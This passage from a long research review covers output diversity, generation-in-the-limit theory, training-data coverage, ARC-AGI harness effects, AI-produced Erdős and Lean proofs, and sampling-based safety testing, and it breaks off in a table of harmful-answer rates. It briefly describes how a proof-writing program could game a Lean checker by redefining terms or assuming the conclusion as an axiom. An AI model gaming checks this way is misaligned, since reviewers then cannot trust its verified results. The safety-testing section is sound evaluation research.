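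A request for originality can also lead to a new stock answer. In the 44-model version of the census, Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit" and received 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request. But durian made up 44% of the answers, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Changing the subject or the examples in the prompt between runs will probably produce more varied ideas than repeatedly asking for something unusual. Asking for several ideas in one answer may also help, since most of the rare metaphors for time appeared only in menus.

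Karouzos and colleagues are less optimistic. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, because stopping the Think model from writing out its reasoning did not restore diversity in its final answers. This is a narrow test, because they did not try other prompts. The census also provides evidence against their conclusion, since 22 of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave less conventional answers without it.

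Fortier and colleagues argue that if convergence begins in pretraining, changes after post-training may not be enough. But prompts can still change a preference that arises in pretraining, and theirs cut the river's share from 82% to 27% without any training. The stronger reason to change the training is that most users will not write special prompts, so they will get the model's default variety.

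Training for variety can have side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to match the spread of people's answers instead of a single correct one. On new survey questions, the average distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. But Jo reports that a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

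## What does the coverage of the training data allow a model to produce?

A model can produce valid text that its training data does not contain, and the best models now solve many puzzles that their designers have kept unpublished. But models are more reliable on material that is common in the data. Their success on new cases seems to depend on whether they can build them from familiar parts.

*Training-data coverage* is how much of the range of possible tasks and valid texts the training data represents. *Breadth* is how much of the range of valid outputs a model produces. Good coverage does not guarantee breadth. The web mentions many kinds of tree, but 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" in Parikh's census were "oak". Breadth can also exceed coverage. For example, a program that learns addition from a few thousand sums can then add any two numbers.

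### A game of examples

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study what can be generated from examples alone. They treat generation as a game between an adversary and a generator. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all even numbers. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

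The adversary secretly picks one language from the list as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each reveal, the generator must name a string in the target that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether it was right. It wins if, after some finite number of turns, it never makes another mistake.

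Suppose the list contains only "even numbers" and "multiples of 4", and the adversary has revealed 4, 8, 12 and 20. A cautious generator outputs only multiples of 4, such as 16 and 24, and never makes a mistake because these are valid under both rules. But if the rule is "even numbers", it misses 6, 10 and every other even number that isn't divisible by 4. A bold generator outputs 6, which is wrong if the rule is "multiples of 4". Seeing more multiples of 4 can't show which rule is correct, because an adversary using the even numbers can withhold 6 for an arbitrarily long time.

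The cautious generator succeeds without knowing the rule. In earlier theory, learners had to name the rule, a task called identification. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible even for some simple lists of possible rules. One such list contains "all whole numbers from n upwards" for every n, positive or negative, and also "all whole numbers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, ... until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", which it eventually must because that could be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. This eventually reveals every whole number, so the target is "all whole numbers", but the learner never stops changing its guess. A generator can succeed on this list by always naming a number larger than any it has seen.

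Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can win the generation game for every countable list of languages. On each turn, the algorithm considers more of the list and keeps a chain of languages that fit the revealed strings, each contained in the one before. It then outputs a string from the narrowest language in the chain. The target eventually joins the chain, and every narrower language in the chain is contained in it, so every string the algorithm outputs from then on is valid.

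### Validity against breadth

The algorithm can never detect when it has become narrow enough, so it may keep narrowing forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a small part of the valid range. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid both.

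A generator has full breadth if it can eventually produce every unseen string of the target language and nothing else. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this is impossible for most collections of languages, for a large class of generators that includes those based on next-token prediction. A companion paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), extends the result to all generators by showing that full breadth is possible exactly when the target language can be identified. For example, a generator that must cover all the even numbers when that is the rule, and only the multiples of 4 when it is not, has to tell the two rules apart.

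Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings doesn't help much, because the task is still impossible for the regular languages. These are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, and they are far simpler than human languages.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that validity with full breadth becomes possible for every countable collection of languages if the generator also sees strings labelled as invalid. For example, labelling 6 as invalid rules out "even numbers". The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such negative examples, reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

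Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training reduced the variety of OLMo's stories. Preference data may be a poor source of negative examples because it can mark one of two acceptable answers as the loser, so the model learns what people like less rather than what is invalid.

### How much of the language a generator can reach

Full breadth is a severe standard, so in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured breadth by degree. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and ask what share of the first N the generator ever produces:

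lower density = lim inf (as N → ∞) of (number of the first N strings that the generator produces) / N

The "lim inf" is roughly the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. Among the even numbers, the multiples of 4 have a density of 1/2 and the powers of 2 have a density of 0, although both sets are infinite. The 2024 algorithm's output can have a density of 0. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that always achieves at least 1/8, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this guarantee to 1/2, the best possible.

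A generator with a density of 1/2 can still miss infinitely many strings, so this result is consistent with the impossibility of full breadth. The limit comes from the rules of the game. The players take turns and the generator can't use a string that the adversary has already revealed, so the adversary can claim about half of the target's strings even if the generator knows the target. A generator that names nine strings per turn could reach 90%, so the result doesn't mean that a language model must miss half of all valid texts.

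The 2025 paper on partial enumeration also links breadth to coverage. In its version of the problem, the adversary may withhold part of the target forever. If the strings it reveals have a density of α in the target, the algorithm can still generate only valid strings in the long run, with a density of at least α/2, so 40% coverage guarantees at least 20%. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) reaches the same guarantee with a different algorithm. The algorithm may generate strings that the adversary would never reveal, so developers who remove hazardous material from the data can't be sure that it will stay out of the output.

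A model could cover half of all valid texts and still produce almost nothing on some topic or in some style. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. By this stricter measure, some collections of possible targets force the density down to 0 even when the strings lie along a single line. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, there may be no generator that is best for every target, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most.

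The game requires a generator to stop making mistakes after some point, which real models don't do. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow a generator to err forever as long as the share of wrong turns stays below a limit. For every rate above zero, they found a collection of languages that a generator can generate from at that rate but not at any lower one. Some collections that are otherwise impossible become possible even when the share of errors must fall to zero, as it does if the errors come on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. But all these collections are uncountable, and computer programs can define only countably many languages, so the result probably has little to do with why present models hallucinate.

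### From the game to real models

The main theorem shows that a generator that learns only from existing examples can do more than repeat them. This is a good argument against the claim that a model's output must be derivative because the model was trained on text. But the theorem requires little novelty, since a generator that keeps listing new multiples of 4 satisfies it.

The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how much data a generator needs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) explain why in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common. If a generator has seen only those 1,000, no new string is guaranteed to be valid, so it may need 1,001 examples. Two languages with short descriptions can share an enormous number of strings. For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow doubly exponentially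 with the number of candidates. For context-free languages, which include the nested structures common in programming languages, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number in general, even for two candidates.

These results describe worst cases. Ordinary text has regularities that an adversary would try to hide, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan agree that developers should use them. Other assumptions in the game make the generator's task easier. Most of the work on it sets no limit on computation, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out, and the generator remembers every example, which neither people nor real models do, according to *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026). The theorems therefore establish what examples can and cannot guarantee in principle, but experiments are needed to find out what actual models do with their data.

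### Common facts and rare words

Models answer questions more accurately about people and places that appear more often in their training data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found this for Pythia-12B and every other model it tested whose training data could be inspected. The frequency of the name used in the question also mattered, so a model may answer a question correctly with a common name but get it wrong with a rarer name for the same person or place.

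How often a fact appears in the training data only partly explains whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training. The model generally recalled frequent facts better, but it forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer.

Grammar shows a similar pattern with more exceptions. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that models perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), seven models compared pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. When very rare words replaced common ones, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on one passive construction but barely changed on causative sentences (73.8% to 74.1%). When six models had to answer yes or no instead, accuracy on causatives also fell, from 93.1% to 83.9%. Rare words evidently make a grammatical rule harder to apply,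 but a lower score doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule.

Too much exposure to one pattern can also cause mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a frequent pairing of a subject and a task overrides the evidence in the prompt. For example, if a user changes one detail of a famous riddle, the model might still give the answer to the original.

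### New combinations of familiar parts

Most new requests combine things that the training data covers separately. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) specifies exactly when a model can handle such a combination by substitution alone.

If a model learns that "Where was the author of *Emma* born?" and "Where was the author of *Persuasion* born?" have the same answer, it has some evidence that the two descriptions are interchangeable. If it also learns when the author of *Emma* died, it can answer the same question about the author of *Persuasion*, even if that question never appeared in training. Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs that a learner can reach from its training examples through a chain of such swaps. They measure the strength of the evidence for a swap by k, the number of questions on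 which the two descriptions have given the same answer.

Small models of the GPT-2 design, trained on invented two-step problems with 50 symbols, were more accurate on new combinations inside the coverage when k was higher. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar steps was already reachable at k = 1, so an ideal learner could have solved them all, but the real models did not. Even with 10,000 examples and very long training, they improved slowly on combinations with little evidence. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the same as guessing.

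The amount of training data required for perfect accuracy on new combinations grew with the number of symbols at about the same rate for models of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. Training the models to write out the intermediate step reduced this amount but did not fully solve problems in which one symbol affects the answer by two routes.

Chang and colleagues assigned the answers at random, so no learner could have done better than guess at a step that never appeared in training. They did this to isolate substitution from other ways of generalising. Real subjects have structure, so someone who has learned how addition works can add numbers that appear in no example. The experiment therefore shows the limit of substitution rather than of language models in general, although it offers a plausible reason why real models struggle with rare combinations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization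 in Transformers* (2026) measures on a continuous scale how well training covers the operations that make up a whole task.

### Good answers that are rare

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" for something else, the probability that a trained model gives to good responses. The paper is about *best-of-N* sampling, in which a program draws N answers and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. Its measure is the share of responses, drawn from the data's own distribution, that are at least N times less likely under the model:

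Cov_N = P( data probability / model probability ≥ N )

Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work well. For example, 300 samples will probably include a correct answer if the model gives one 1% of the time. If it gives one only once in a million times, the samples will almost certainly all be wrong, and even a perfect test won't find a correct answer among them.

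The average prediction penalty, which developers usually track, can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose the right reply is "yes" once in 1,000 cases and a small training sample happens to contain only "no". A model that fits the sample exactly gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its average penalty over all cases is then infinite, even though it misses only one response in 1,000. In an experiment with graph puzzles, a related average measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success when the model generated many responses.

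This theory assumes that the training data contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues think good coverage is unlikely otherwise, but they don't prove that a model can never do well on a task that its training data covers poorly. A reliable test can pick out a rare good answer only if the model's probability of giving it is not too small.

### Do models only interpolate?

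Critics who call language models "derivative" often mean that the models only interpolate, filling in gaps between examples without being able to go beyond them. The distinction is clear for a single measured quantity. If the examples run from 4 to 20, 6 is interpolation and 24 is extrapolation.

When each case is described by many numbers, a new case usually counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In high dimensions, almost no new case does. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the hull of n of them fills at most n/2ᵈ of the ball's volume. The hull of ten trillion points in 100 dimensions would fill less than one part in 10¹⁷, and language models typically represent text with far more than 100 numbers. By this definition, nearly every new input requires extrapolation,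 so the complaint that models can only interpolate is false.

Falling outside the convex hull of the training data is weak evidence that a sentence is novel, because a change as small as an extra comma may be enough to put it there. It is also unclear how often new sentences fall outside the hull, since sentences follow rules that confine them to a small part of the space, and nobody knows how many dimensions that part has.

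The even-number game shows a deeper problem with the complaint. The number 6 lies between two examples but may break the rule, while 24 lies beyond all of them and is valid either way. Whether a case falls between the examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can handle it. The model needs to have learned what makes the case valid, and the obvious way to test this is to give it problems it is unlikely to have been trained on.

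### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI tests try to do this. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle gives a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the solver has to work out the pattern and apply it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The organisers report leading scores only on puzzles they have not published.

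The newsletter writer Alberto recalls in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-2 still seemed very hard a year and a half earlier. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, the best comparable score was above 60%.

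| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, official test set-up |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

These percentages measure how efficiently a model solves each level compared with a human, rather than the share of games it solves. The score on each level is (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The early scores therefore made the models look worse than a count of solved levels would have.

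The scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model under the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes from the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, or 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which overstates the progress between the two models because Sol's score came from a different harness.

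OpenAI had already argued that the official set-up handicapped its models, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as fair if every customer can use them, but not software built around the test. That distinction seems sensible, since a person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

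With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The designers had built coverage of the first game into the harness, and that coverage did not transfer to the second.

Training on similar puzzles could have a milder version of the same effect. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of puzzles of the same type. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's jump on the benchmark to better logical reasoning. The Decoder notes that practice on similar games is also a plausible cause, though nobody outside Anthropic can check.

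Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, gives some support to the second explanation. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

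## Have language models produced anything new to the world?

Language models have produced something new, at least in mathematics. In 2026 they solved problems that had been open for decades, and computers have checked every step of many of the proofs. The evidence that the solutions contain deep new ideas is weaker, and there is little sign so far that a model has opened up a new line of research.

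In 2025 the answer was much less clear. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) asked whether models with high exam scores were intelligent or were only drawing on existing knowledge, since they might have seen the questions in training. In online debates that year, some sceptics denied that models had produced any novel insights. Others accepted that models had produced a few, but thought these proved little because randomly generated words would eventually express an insight too. They wanted to see a model produce insights about as often as human scientists do, and recognise them.

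The clearest early example of novelty came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős raised in 1946. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats the result as proof that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics.

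### Generating candidates and checking them

A model that is usually wrong can still make discoveries if something reliable checks its answers. A program samples many answers from the model, tests each one and keeps those that pass. This requires output variance, because repeated sampling would not help if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

How far anyone can trust the answers that pass depends on the checker. If it accepts every right answer, then:

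share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability that a candidate is right, and f is the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one. Suppose a program draws 10,000 candidates:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, f = 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| p doubled to 0.2% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| f cut to 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

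Even if a higher temperature doubled the share of right candidates, five out of six accepted answers would still be wrong. Drawing more candidates would not lower that fraction, because right and wrong accepted answers would increase in proportion. A better checker solves most of the problem without changing the model.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step and either accepts or rejects the whole proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

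The wording of a formal statement can make a large difference to whether resolving it solves the original problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a proof-searching program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom later reviewed the nine in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that they belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In the other three, the program had settled some parts of the problem, a variant of it, or some readings of an ambiguous term.

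A program could also cheat the checker by redefining a term in the question so that the statement becomes trivially true, or by assuming the conclusion as an axiom. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a tool that requires the original statement and definitions, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

Solutions to some open problems can be checked without Lean. In these problems, the solution is an object, such as a particular graph, that is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI has a separate set of them, each with a checking program written for it. Such programs are harder to get right, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might not have recognised a correct solution.

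### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements by AI companies are a poor guide to how often models make discoveries, because companies publish successes without saying how many problems the model failed on, how much the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to fill these gaps. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

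Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, though it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. The models may well be more capable than these results suggest, because they had to use Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

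Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved five problems in all. These attempts show how much the outcome varied, but they don't count as a benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, at first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
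| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

One attempt per problem can understate what a model can do, because a model that solves a problem a third of the time will usually fail on a single attempt. Money also mattered, since the successful attempts on problems 548 and 571 cost $363 and $617. Repeated attempts did not always help, though. Across all its runs, Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If those attempts had averaged a 2% chance of success, at least one would very probably have succeeded.

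Problem 1 is an example of these results. It concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With n numbers, doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the fraction could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra proved that it can, given enough numbers. The proof does not show how many numbers are needed. Bloom found a more natural way to express the argument while trying to understand it.

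By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them, not accounting for errors.

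OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs and clarify conditions.

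About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. One of them is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was fairly confident in that proof because of its Lean certificate, but he added that humans so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the text unclear.

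The other 58% depend on human readers, who disagree about the writing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects several of their opinions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

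OpenAI said a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every paper. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to the model, and Sutherland told Scientific American that they should treat the claim as unverified, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Doubts about how the model was used affect how much credit it deserves for a Lean proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

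Another OpenAI result shows that people still need to check whether a Lean proof matches the paper published with it. In September, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

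In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not made public. Their check is good evidence that the result is true, but mathematicians can't yet learn much from the proof.

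### Establishing that a result is new

No tool verifies that a result is new the way Lean verifies that a proof is correct. To show that a result is new, someone has to search everything published, including papers that use different terms for the same idea.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, and the site listed the problems as open only because Bloom didn't know of those papers. The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. A perfect proof checker would not have caught the mistake, since the proofs could all have been correct without being new.

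The 2026 results are stronger evidence of novelty. Bloom chose the 68 problems himself, and most had received a great deal of attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely. He had criticised the use of his website as a test of AI because many of the problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He and Adamczewski nevertheless call the solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, a watershed.

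A solution can be absent from the literature even though most of the ideas behind it have been published. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI had apparently overlooked in its first announcement. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Adamczewski and Bloom describe a continuum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in ways that count as proper research. They say experts can need considerable time to decide where a solution falls on that continuum.

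Comparing an output with published work can't show whether it used someone's unpublished ideas. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the two are right, the solution could owe some of its ideas to other people even if it appears in no earlier publication.

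### Research ideas and papers

Most research has no automatic checker, and the results there are less impressive. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts in language technology rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers but slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model generated on a topic were distinct, so drawing more samples soon stopped helping.

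*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested whether the ideas worked. Forty-three researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. An idea can evidently seem new because nobody has yet found its flaws.

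Some of the apparent novelty is also unrecognised borrowing. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed much of this. Blind raters who aren't looking for a source could easily rate such a document as highly novel.

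These three studies used models that are now old, so newer models may do better. More recent evidence comes from the overall rate of discovery in different fields. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plotted public data and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no dramatic change in optimisation. It describes its comparison as loose and predates OpenAI's October release. Reliable checking can't fully explain the differences between fields, because many proposed optimisations are also easy to test.

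### Which charges of derivativeness survive

Language models can produce things that people have not already written. Comparator accepted Astra's disproof of problem 1, and nobody had published one before. The sceptics' comparison with random words also fails, at least for these problems, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, while random text would practically never produce a valid proof of this length.

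A milder criticism is that models recombine known techniques, and this is true of many of the results that experts have examined. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. But much of human mathematics also recombines known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even famous problems can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

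The second part of the Yang–Mills problem may be a better test. It requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and Witten believes there is no comparable earlier work for a model to draw on. He guesses a solution is far off. If a model found one soon, recombination would be a much less convincing explanation.

The criticism that models do not originate research programmes has not yet been refuted. The benchmark tests whether a model can answer Erdős's questions, but Erdős was celebrated as much for asking them as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

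There are hints that this could change. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions that the 722 manuscripts answer, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model has not yet gone from posing and answering narrow questions to setting out a programme that other researchers would want to spend years on.

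## How does output variance affect safety testing?

Output variance makes a single safe answer weak evidence of safety, because the next answer to the same prompt may be harmful. When researchers sampled answers to the same requests thousands of times, many requests that had produced safe answers under greedy decoding also produced harmful ones. Testers therefore need to measure how often harmful answers occur. These rates are unreliable, because a small change in a prompt's wording can shift them by orders of magnitude and automatic judges make mistakes.

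### What clean samples prove

The *query risk* of a prompt is the probability that one sampled answer to it is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write it as:

query risk(c) = P( h(x, c) = 1 )

Here c is the prompt, x is an answer drawn from the model, and h is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The number applies to one exact prompt at one set of sampling settings.

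If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer, a tester who samples one answer will miss the problem 99% of the time. Even if the chance is 50%, half of such tests will miss it.

More samples narrow the possibilities. As with any rare answer, n independent samples all miss the harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the query risk. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

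(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Clean samples, with no harmful ones | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If n independent samples contain no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of a harmful answer is about 3/n, so showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no harmful answers. The true risk may be far below this bound, or even zero. A single harmful answer among the n samples raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The tester has to fix n in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each harmful answer will eventually get a long run without one by luck.

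Even very small risks of harmful answers matter because people use the models so much. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that receives a million queries a day. If each query has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the service will produce at least one a day on average.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested what a single answer misses by giving five open-weight assistants the plain form of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

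| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
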